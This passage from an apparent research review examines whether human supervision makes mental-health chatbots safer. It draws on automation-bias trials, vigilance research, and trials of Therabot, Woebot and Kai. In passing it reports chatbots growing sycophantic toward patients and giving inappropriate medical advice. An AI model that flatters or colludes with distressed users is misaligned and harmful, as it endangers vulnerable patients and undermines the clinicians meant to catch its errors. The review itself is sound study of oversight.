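| Safer chatbot, less alert clinician | 25 | 40% | 50% | 20 |

In the last row, the developer has halved the number of harmful replies, and the clinician has become less alert because she seldom finds one. Patients are still better off than in the first row, but she prevents five harmful replies a month instead of 15 for the same hours of reading. A service might therefore do more good by spending some of her time on improving the chatbot.

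The formula gives a tactless remark the same weight as encouragement to commit suicide. It also assumes that review never makes a reply worse, but the physicians who edited the work of Google's g-AMIE sometimes made the diagnosis worse.

### Why rare errors are hard to notice

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a clock face in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Scult and colleagues draw on this line of research to argue against reviewing every message. They expect that as the software improves, the reviewer's work will change from clinical judgement to watching for infrequent errors. Reading a conversation is more engaging than watching a clock face, so the half-hour figure may not apply exactly to transcripts.

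People are also more likely to miss things that are rare, even over short periods. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) reported a later series of experiments, in which people could still tell a target from clutter about as well when targets were rare, but were more inclined to answer that nothing was there.

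A reviewer of chatbot replies could develop the same habit. If the 50 harmful replies were scattered among 10,000, she would read 199 acceptable ones for each harmful one. A larger volume also leaves her less time for each reply. If software has removed the crudest errors, those that remain will tend to be plausible. Researchers at Microsoft and Imperial College London have warned that invented information may become harder to detect as AI grows more sophisticated, according to The News International's *AI at work may create new psychological demands for employees, study warns*. Their warning is a prediction, without data on how much detection has fallen.

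### Automation bias among physicians

A reviewer who reads every word may still accept a bad reply if she trusts the software more than her own judgement. This tendency, called automation bias, predates generative AI. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. The mistake led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

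The most direct test with a language model is a randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues, published in NEJM AI in 2026. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan took part between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients.

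The physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference sources, but they didn't have to. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), specified errors that would be subtle but that a trained doctor could identify. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

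Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval in the preprint, 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. The flawed-advice group received erroneous advice on only half of its cases, so if the whole loss came from those cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

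The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the 14-point gap is harder to interpret. Even a physician who recognised and ignored every planted error would have had to solve those three cases without good advice from ChatGPT, which the comparison group had. Part of the gap may reflect the benefit of that advice. For the same reason, the trial does not give a value for the "chance of noticing" in the formula. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial also can't show how much the training helped, only that it did not fully protect them from the errors.

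The study's other limits are its small sample, its restriction to one country, its invented cases and its use of a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Errors were also far more common than they would be in a good product, which might have made the physicians more suspicious than usual. If so, they would do worse when errors are rare.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports on a study of 223 health professionals making simulated diagnoses. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice made accuracy lower than it was without AI. The paper also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This is discouraging for therapy, where no laboratory test can show whether a reply was appropriate.

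Experience offers clinicians some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

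Evidence from ordinary clinics is more reassuring, though indirect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who did not. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. But nobody planted errors in that output, so physicians who copied mostly correct material might have written much the same notes as colleagues who worked everything out themselves.

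### Therapists and peer supporters

All of these results come from medical diagnosis and consultations. The evidence from mental health care is more limited and does not include a good estimate of how many harmful AI replies a therapist would catch.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, tested whether therapists can distinguish AI replies from human ones. They took 90 questions from an online forum where licensed therapists answer the public, and paired one therapist's answer to each question with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Then 23 licensed therapists and 150 members of the public each rated the answers to three questions, without being told that AI had written any of them. Both groups found the AI answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive than the therapists' answers. The researchers then asked how likely it was that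 AI had written each answer, and neither group was particularly good at identifying the AI answers.

The therapists might still have recognised a dangerous answer, but the study could not test this because the researchers had checked beforehand that none was harmful. Each answer also stood alone, so the study could not test whether therapists notice when a chatbot becomes steadily more agreeable over a long conversation. Forum posts may also not represent the therapists' best work. The results do suggest that reviewers should not treat warmth or clarity as a sign that a reply is sound, since a language model can produce both whatever the quality of its advice.

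In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose treatments for depression based on patient descriptions, sometimes with a software recommendation that could be wrong. Overall, the recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' agreement with a panel of expert psychopharmacologists. Incorrect recommendations reduced that agreement when they came with a brief, easily understood explanation. Choosing an antidepressant is part of mental health care, but it is more like diagnosis than like deciding what to say to a patient in distress.

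Trials of software that helps people write supportive messages have mostly measured whether the messages improve. *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations in text-based peer-to-peer mental health support* (Sharma et al., 2023) describes a randomised trial with 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online peer support platform. One group wrote replies alone. The other could ask an assistant called HAILEY for suggestions to make a draft more empathic, then accept, change or ignore them. Replies from the second group showed 19.6% more empathy on an automated measure. Among volunteers who said they found it difficult to give support, the gain was 38.9%. The volunteers had no clinical licence, and the trial did not test whether they would reject a harmful suggestion.

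A newer trial, *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie and colleagues, 2025), used AI to train people before they saw clients. It randomised 94 novice counsellors to practise with a simulated patient, either with or without AI feedback on their replies. Those who received feedback got better at reflecting what the patient had said and at asking questions. Those who only practised did not improve and became less empathic. Like the TalkLife trial, it shows that an assistive tool can improve what a person writes, but not that the person can correct the tool.

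Researchers could measure detection directly by hiding known harmful replies in realistic transcripts, at a rate close to that of a real service, and asking therapists to review the transcripts. They could vary the rate and the number of transcripts, and include some problems that develop over many turns. Therapists would first have to agree on which replies were harmful. That would be difficult for sycophancy, because the line between supporting a patient and colluding with her depends partly on the therapist's school of therapy.

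### When review becomes a formality

In November 2026 the American Psychological Association completed a guide for employers on introducing AI at work. It is not specific to health care, but it deals with the conditions under which people can check software properly. Gavazzi (2026), in *Deploying AI into workplaces*, summarises its warning that human review becomes a "rubber stamp" unless the reviewer has four things: time, expertise, independent information, and authority to overrule the tool without penalty. (Gavazzi, a psychologist, also belongs to the work group behind Division 29's report.)

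Independent information about the patient is the condition services are most likely to overlook. A therapist who sees the patient weekly may know that the husband the patient complains about has just lost his job. A reviewer employed by the chatbot's developer sees only the transcript, which gives the same one-sided account the chatbot was given, so she may find the chatbot's sympathy reasonable.

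Reviewers may also have less expertise or authority than their role suggests. A company could save money by hiring recent graduates as reviewers, but the mammography results suggest that inexperienced people are the most likely to follow bad advice. A clinician may have the right to switch off a chatbot but hesitate to do so if her manager treats every interruption as a complaint about the product.

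These conditions seem necessary for effective review but may not be sufficient. In Qazi's trial, flawed advice from ChatGPT lowered physicians' scores even though they were qualified, had about 12 minutes per case, could consult other sources, and were free to ignore ChatGPT.

The Taiwanese news report *企業導入AI衝擊職場心理 最新心理學指南列七大關鍵目標* (林, 2026) lists the seven objectives of a psychology guide to workplace AI as stakes, trust and reliance, accountability, job design, expertise, fair process and monitoring. The guide separates findings tested over decades of work on automated systems from emerging findings about generative AI. It is practical advice, not a compliance standard. It recommends that organisations discuss a checklist with the people concerned before a major AI project begins, and return to the objectives after any major change in how the work is done. A clinic could reasonably count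 a new version of its chatbot as such a change.

### Reasoning first

Division 29's report recommends that psychologists reach their own view before they consult AI. Some experimental evidence supports this. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which seeing an AI recommendation first made both physicians and laypeople more deferential to it. Physicians deferred especially strongly when an explanation from a language model came first. The research did not involve therapists.

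Clinicians can easily reason through a diagnosis or risk assessment before seeing the AI's output. For a chatbot's replies, the review screen could show the patient's message and hide the reply until the clinician had noted what a good answer should do. Clinicians could not do this for thousands of messages, but it might be feasible for those that mention suicide. Cooper and colleagues also suggest treating AI-generated material as something to analyse critically, rather than as a draft that needs light editing.

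Having the software explain its recommendations seems a less promising remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Jacobs and colleagues found the same with antidepressants.

### Automated second checks

A warning from a second system may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and a design similar to Qazi's. The physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating, which was the average of ratings from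 three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

That is a useful gain, though the interval is too wide to tell whether it is large or trivial. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which one helped. The results may also overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and the three checking models had no particular reason to repeat them. In ordinary use, language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes as each other, and a green light would then make the clinician more confident in a bad answer.

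The formula still shows why a second check is attractive. Suppose a clinician notices 60% of harmful replies before delivery, an automated checker flags 70%, and their misses are unrelated. Together they would miss 12% (0.4 × 0.3), so 6 of the 50 harmful replies would take effect, instead of 20 with the clinician alone. The real figure would probably be higher, because people often miss the same subtle replies that the software misses. The clinician may also read less carefully once she knows the checker has passed a reply.

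This evidence also comes from diagnosis. ASTRA's developers tested their therapy monitor on its own and did not measure whether it helped clinicians review transcripts better.

### Planted errors

Airport X-ray systems add images of fictional weapons to pictures of real bags, partly to keep screeners alert. A clinic could similarly add replies known to be bad to a reviewer's queue, then tell her which ones she missed. Experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 offer some support for this approach. Most of their attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed, but short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. The experiments involved searching images, and no comparable trial has tested the method with therapy transcripts.

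Planted errors would also let a service estimate how often its reviewers notice mistakes. If a reviewer caught 24 of 40 planted errors, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. That is imprecise, but far better than assuming that review works because someone does it. The estimate's value would depend on how realistic the errors were, because a reviewer who caught every crude one might still miss sycophancy. The service would also need a reliable way to stop planted replies from reaching patients and fictional emergencies from sending staff to someone's home.

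### Caseload limits and sampling

The calculations in the table above support caseload limits better than any trial does. A therapist who can read every transcript instead of one in ten prevents 15 harmful replies instead of 1.5. However, she has to read ten times as much and may become less alert as she does. A sensible limit would therefore cover how long therapists review without a break as well as how many patients they have.

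A limit has little effect if the employer does not count review as work. Gavazzi notes that checking and correcting AI output adds labour that organisations rarely count. According to The News International, the researchers from Microsoft and Imperial College London want employers to measure the demands of supervising AI and include them in job roles. A therapist might then have fewer appointments in a week when she has many transcripts to read.

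Reviewing a sample of replies protects patients mainly by revealing recurring faults, which developers can correct so that the AI produces fewer harmful replies. Grow Therapy corrected its coach's sycophancy this way. A random sample also gives an estimate of how often the AI gives bad replies, but if the reviewer misses 40% of the bad replies she reads, the estimate will be 40% too low.

Software that selects suspicious conversations may also make the clinicians who read them more alert. In the earlier workload example, selection raised the share of reviewed conversations containing a disclosure of risk from 1% to about 15%, and Wolfe's experiments suggest that people search better when there is more to find. Scult and colleagues claim that concentrating clinicians' attention reduces fatigue and automation bias. This is plausible, but they did not test it against full review, and clinicians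 could still come to trust whatever the software doesn't flag.

### Keeping the skill to review

Cooper and colleagues list deskilling among the risks of AI in psychotherapy. The clearest warning so far comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

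If therapists lose skill in the same way, supervision will get worse over time even if the rules stay the same. A therapist who mostly approves drafts gets less practice at deciding what to say, and she needs that judgement to recognise a bad draft. Gavazzi's summary of the workplace guide raises a particular concern about newer professionals, because relying on a tool can reduce the experience that builds their skill. Someone who trained with AI suggestions from the first week may have no independent standard for judging them.

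Clinics could have reviewers keep treating some patients without AI, and keep trainees from using AI suggestions until they can manage a session alone. The trial of novice counsellors suggests that AI can also help build skill when it gives feedback on a reply the counsellor has already written. The trial measured only short-term changes in practice sessions, so it is unknown whether counsellors trained this way would later be better at catching a chatbot's errors.

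## Outcomes and harms with and without human supervision

To find out whether supervision makes patients safer, researchers could randomly assign patients to two groups, give both the same chatbot, have clinicians supervise only one group, and count the harms in each.

Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing a chatbot with the same chatbot under less human supervision. An October 2026 review of student trials, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, lists the comparisons researchers have used as waiting lists, information materials, simple digital tools and other chatbots.

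In the trial, the supervised group could appear to suffer more harm because supervisors reading transcripts would find problems that went unnoticed in the unsupervised group. To avoid this, assessors who didn't know which group a patient was in could read transcripts from both groups afterwards. An ethics board would also be unlikely to let researchers leave suicidal patients without help, so the unsupervised group would probably get automatic referrals to crisis lines. The trial would then measure what clinicians add to software safeguards, which is what most services need to know.

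Without that trial, the evidence is indirect and comes from trials of supervised chatbots, older research on internet therapy with and without a human guide, and reports of harm among people who used chatbots alone.

### Therabot and its monitors

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau published it in the journal NEJM AI in March 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot ran on two language models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, which its developers had further trained on therapy dialogues written by experts.

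At the start of the trial, 142 participants had symptoms of major depression, 116 had symptoms of generalised anxiety and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder. Many were in more than one of these groups. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes participants as diagnosed, but according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) they reported their own symptoms. The trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis.

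The app prompted participants to chat every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. On average they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours with it, but the number of messages ranged from 1 to 1,557 per person.

Scores on the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression questionnaire, fell by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting-list group after four weeks, and by 7.93 and 4.22 points after eight weeks. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* also reports large effects on anxiety, at 0.84 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. The effect on weight concerns was 0.82 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.63 after eight.

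Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms. Some of that improvement would have happened without Therabot, since people on the waiting list improved more than two-fifths as much. The 3.5-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of Therabot's effect, and it is still a worthwhile benefit. It may be too high, because participants knew whether they had the chatbot and rated their own symptoms. About 27% were also receiving other treatment. Only seven people dropped out, which is very few for an app trial.

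Staff read all of Therabot's replies, but only after participants had received them. If a reply was inappropriate, staff contacted the participant to correct it. They intervened 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it gave medical advice. Olisaeloka and colleagues call this a human-in-the-loop approach, though strictly it was human-on-the-loop because staff did not approve replies before they were sent.

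If Therabot sent one reply for each message it received, staff corrected about one reply in 2,100, or one for every eight participants. At that rate, reviewers for a service with 100,000 similar users would have to find and correct about 12,000 replies among some 26 million over the same period. The true number of bad replies may be higher, because staff could correct only the ones they noticed.

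The trial therefore tested Therabot together with its monitors. Monitoring probably doesn't explain much of the fall in depression. To produce the whole 3.5-point difference, each of the 28 interventions would have had to lower a participant's score by an extra 13 points, nearly half the scale. Participants may also have trusted the chatbot more because people were watching it, but the trial can't show how much that mattered.

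Monitoring affects the trial's evidence on safety much more than its evidence on symptoms. Nobody knows what would have happened in the 15 safety cases if staff had not stepped in. Therabot had software that screened messages for signs of crisis, so some of these people might have got help anyway. A company that released the same chatbot without monitors could reasonably cite the trial as evidence that it relieves symptoms over eight weeks, but not that it is safe without monitoring.

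The Therabot researchers caution that generative AI can endanger users in a crisis if no clinician oversees it. In July 2026, Dartmouth reported that Therabot was in beta testing and that several trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start. Jacobson and Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, have founded a company to bring it to patients. They have a financial interest in Therabot's success, though the clinician oversight they call for would make it more expensive to run.

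### Other supervised chatbots

Patients in group cognitive behavioural therapy in Britain's National Health Service used a chatbot called Limbic Care alongside their groups, while clinicians supervised and monitored the conversations for harmful replies. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, with extra software to interpret patients' messages and keep the conversation safe. *Generative AI-Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement in Group Therapy* (Habicht and colleagues, 2025) reported better attendance and recovery among patients who used the chatbot than among those given standard workbooks. The study was observational, so the patients who used the chatbot may have been more motivated to begin with. Several of its authors worked for Limbic.

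*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* was a randomised trial that compared six weeks of self-directed use of a generative tool, without a therapy group, against digital workbooks. People did more of the exercises with the AI tool, but their symptoms did not improve more. The British patients' better results could be due to their therapist-led groups or to the weaker design of their study.

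The pilot in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* also combined group therapy with a chatbot. Students attended four weekly sessions and used the chatbot, which was based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in between. Nineteen students started and 17 finished. Their anxiety fell by an average of 3 points on the 21-point GAD-7 questionnaire, while depression did not change significantly. The researchers reported no adverse events or inappropriate replies.

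The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the chatbot, the group sessions and the passage of time. The students also seem to have used the chatbot very little. They were active on a median of 23 days but exchanged a median of only 15 messages, so on many days they may have opened the app without writing anything. All of them had mild to moderate symptoms, and the researchers had excluded anyone with a current disorder or suicidal thoughts, so there were few problems for a supervisor to catch.

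In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025), the makers of Woebot randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a generative or a scripted version of their product for two weeks. The generative version used two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and text-curie-001. Participants were about equally satisfied with both versions and felt a similar bond with each. The generative version had a 98% success rate at accurately reflecting a user's problem, compared with 69% for the scripted version.

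Neither group had a serious adverse event. After the trial, staff reviewed all 2,207 replies the models generated and found no diagnoses, medical advice, offensive language or answers to off-topic questions. They judged only three replies undesirable besides the message about being hungover, all in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish.

That record is reassuring, but the chatbot only helped users challenge negative thoughts or list things they were grateful for, and software kept messages about self-harm away from the language model. The review also came too late to protect anyone in the trial. Campellone and colleagues, all affiliated with Woebot Health, gave the two groups different types of chatbot and monitored both for adverse events, so the trial compares generated with scripted text and can't show what monitoring contributed.

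### The Kai trial

The largest of these trials, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), tested a chatbot called Kai on 995 distressed university students in Israel. For 12 weeks, 336 students used Kai, 331 attended weekly 90-minute therapy groups led by licensed psychologists, and 328 were on a waiting list. Kai's software flags messages that may indicate acute distress, and licensed clinicians review them and respond if necessary.

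Students who used Kai ended with anxiety scores about 2 points lower on the GAD-7 than students in group therapy or on a waiting list. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes* reports that, among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% of Kai users were below that level after 12 weeks, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. Kai also reduced depression more than the waiting list did, but symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

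The result looks less dramatic in the average scores. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), probably a second report of the same trial, gives these scores for 977 students. Average anxiety among Kai users fell by less than one point, from 7.22 to 6.31. In group therapy it rose from 7.47 to 8.65, and on the waiting list it rose by about as much. More than half of Kai's advantage therefore came from rising anxiety in the other two groups.

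The trial took place during a long period of national stress, so Kai may have helped students cope with events that made others more anxious. But group therapy did no more for anxiety than the waiting list, so it was an undemanding comparison. Only 64% of the students completed the assessment three months later. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Anat Shoshani, the trial's lead author, is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, the researchers think such a chatbot is probably best used as an adjunct or for early intervention.

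Kai users also became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. This would be sensible for a student who had recovered, but it could delay treatment for one who had not. Clinicians who see only flagged messages would have trouble telling which students had recovered.

The table compares the supervised chatbots. In each study, everyone who used the generative chatbot had the same level of supervision, so none of the results can show what supervision added.

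| Chatbot | Who used it | Comparison | Human review | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 106 adults with depression, anxiety or eating concerns | Waiting list | Staff read all replies after delivery | Symptoms fell more than on the waiting list |
| Limbic Care | Patients in NHS group therapy | Workbooks; not randomised | Clinicians monitored conversations | Better attendance and recovery |
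| Student group-therapy chatbot | 19 students with mild to moderate symptoms | None | Therapists could monitor; software flagged risks | Anxiety fell; no adverse events |
| Generative Woebot | 81 adults | Scripted Woebot | Staff monitored adverse events, then read generated replies after the trial | Similar satisfaction; no serious adverse events |
| Kai | 336 distressed students | Group therapy; waiting list | Clinicians reviewed flagged messages | Lower anxiety than in either comparison group |

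Chatbots can also relieve symptoms with little or no human involvement, at least for a few weeks. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compared a generative therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT and no treatment over three weeks. Depressive symptoms fell significantly in both chatbot groups compared with no treatment. The average user therefore doesn't seem to need a supervisor to feel better in the short term. The benefit of supervision would have to come mainly from helping the minority who get worse or receive dangerous advice, and average scores provide little information about them.

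It is also unclear how long the benefits last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis that found no substantial effects on depression or anxiety after three months. Many of its trials tested older chatbots, however, and the Kai trial did find differences at three months.

### Studies that didn't look for harm

Only seven of the 21 chatbot studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed had any human involvement while patients used the chatbot, and in one of those the research team merely kept in touch with participants. At the other extreme, trained counsellors supervised the chatbot VCounselor in real time, and therapists controlled ExpandXR, which uses AI characters in exposure exercises. Moderators monitored conversations on Clare and Emohaa and reviewed flagged content.

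Only the Therabot and Woebot studies formally monitored adverse events. Without a shared definition of an adverse event, one team might count a tactless reply and another only a hospital admission. No study used a standard instrument to record problems such as invented information or a failed response to a crisis.

Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that systems with several layers of protection, including human oversight, appeared to do consistently better than simpler ones. This is plausible, but the studies are weak evidence for it. They tested different chatbots on different people and varied widely in how thoroughly they checked for problems. Therabot was among the most closely monitored chatbots and also had one of the longest lists of recorded errors. A chatbot whose conversations nobody read would have no recorded errors, which readers could mistake for a better safety record.

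Studies of chatbots for cancer patients also rarely assess safety. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 reports on chatbots offering psychological support. Seventeen assessed, or planned to assess, how users liked the chatbot, but only four did the same for safety or adverse events. Fifteen reports described human or expert oversight, but this count includes experts who only helped to write or check the content during development.

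### Internet therapy with and without a guide

Psychologists have decades of evidence on the related question of whether human guidance affects outcomes in internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients work through written lessons and exercises online. Some programs are unguided, while in others a therapist or coach sends short messages, answers questions and encourages the patient to continue.

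*Computer-based psychological treatments for depression* (Richards and Richardson, 2012) found that programs with therapist support reduced depression by 0.78 standard deviations relative to control groups, compared with 0.58 for programs with administrative support only and 0.36 for those with no support. Dropout was 28% with a therapist, 38% with administrative support and 74% with no support. These figures come from different studies with different patients, so the type of support may not explain all of the difference.

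Dropout can be even higher in ordinary use than in trials. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites a rate of up to 96% for digital programs without human guidance. People who download an app out of curiosity have less reason to finish the program than trial volunteers do.

More recent research has found a smaller gap in effectiveness between guided and unguided treatment. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki et al., 2021) analysed data on 9,751 participants from 39 trials. Guided treatment lowered PHQ-9 scores by 0.8 points more than unguided treatment (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.4), but there was no evidence of a difference after six or twelve months. Guidance made little difference for people with mild symptoms and more for people with moderate or severe depression. Schuster adds that the gap may depend on the disorder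 and may differ outside Western countries.

Patients can also get worse during treatment. Researchers count a patient as deteriorated if their symptoms increase by more than measurement error would explain. In trials of internet treatment for depression, treated patients were less likely to deteriorate than controls, with or without a guide. Ebert and colleagues (2016) found that 3.4% of patients in guided treatment deteriorated, compared with 7.6% of controls. For self-guided treatment, Karyotaki and colleagues (2018) found rates of 5.8% and 9.1%. The controls in the self-guided trials also did worse than those in the guided trials, so the difference between 3.4% and 5.8% should not be attributed entirely to guidance.

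A guide's work differs from that of a chatbot's supervisor, although these findings are often cited in favour of keeping a human involved with chatbots. The guide mainly helps the patient continue with the program. She doesn't need to check its content, because the lessons are written in advance and every patient reads the same text. A chatbot's supervisor has to look for errors in newly generated text and may never contact the patient.

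People without clinical training can provide much of the encouragement that a guide gives patients. Titov and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned patients in an internet program for depression to receive support from either a clinician or a technician who gave no clinical advice. Both groups improved more than a waiting-list group, and to a similar degree. However, a technician would be unlikely to be able to judge whether a chatbot had responded well to a suicidal patient.

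A generative chatbot may also keep patients engaged without a human guide. In the Kai trial, 61% of users were still active after 12 weeks, far more than would be expected from the figures for unguided programs. If chatbots do have this effect, there is less need for a human to send reminders but more need for one to check replies, because a patient who keeps using a chatbot reads more text that no clinician has approved.

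Heavy use is also hard for a supervisor to interpret. Shoshani and colleagues found that very lonely students used Kai about twice as much as students who were not lonely, and that heavier use accounted for their greater fall in anxiety. But long, intense use also recurs in press reports of people harmed by chatbots. A therapist can't tell from the number of messages whether a lonely patient who chats every night is recovering or becoming dependent, so she would have to read some of the conversations or ask the patient.

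### What a small trial can say about rare harm

The risk of serious harm can be above zero even if a trial records none. If a chatbot seriously harms a proportion p of its users, the chance that nobody in a group of n users is seriously harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest plausible risk, by the usual 95% standard, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is very close to 3/n for small risks.

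If a trial has 200 chatbot users and no serious events, the upper limit on the rate of serious events is 3/200, or 1.5%. That result is compatible with a chatbot that seriously harms 1,500 of every 100,000 users. Only people who used the chatbot count towards the denominator, so if half of the 200 participants were on a waiting list, the upper limit is about 3%.

| Users, none seriously harmed | Upper limit of the risk | Possible cases per 100,000 users |
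|---|---|---|
| 19 (student pilot) | 15% | 15,000 |
| 81 (generative Woebot) | 3.6% | 3,600 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |

The actual risk may be far below these limits, but the limits apply only to people like those in the trial and for as long as it lasted. The Woebot trial lasted two weeks and excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year, so it provides very little evidence about a suicidal patient who uses a chatbot for six months.

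Trials of ordinary size have been too small to show incidentally whether supervision reduces serious harm. If 1% of unsupervised users came to serious harm and supervision halved that risk, a trial would need about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the unsupervised risk were 0.1%, it would need about 47,000 in each group.

A university would find it hard to run a trial that large, but a company such as Grow Therapy might be able to. It already compares versions of its coach on different groups of patients, and it could randomly vary the amount of human review in the same way. A smaller trial could instead count harmful replies that went uncorrected for a day, or patients in crisis whom no clinician contacted, because these are much more common than serious injuries. It would have to assume that preventing them also prevents injuries.

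### Harms outside trials

Most reports of serious harm concern people who used a general-purpose chatbot with no clinician involved. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026 about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome, 35 described a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospital admission. ChatGPT featured in 51 of the 71 articles and Character.AI in 10.

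These numbers are counts of articles, so a death covered by ten newspapers is counted ten times. They also depend on what journalists find newsworthy. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, and families are more likely to sue over a death than over a less serious harm. Most of the evidence came from chat logs or screenshots, and only one article relied on police or medical records. Only four articles mentioned any alternative explanation for what had happened.

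The reports also don't show how many people used chatbots in similar ways and came to no harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. At roughly the global suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 1,500 of them would die by suicide every week even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some would have talked to it shortly before they died, so a death that follows a conversation is weak evidence that the conversation caused it.

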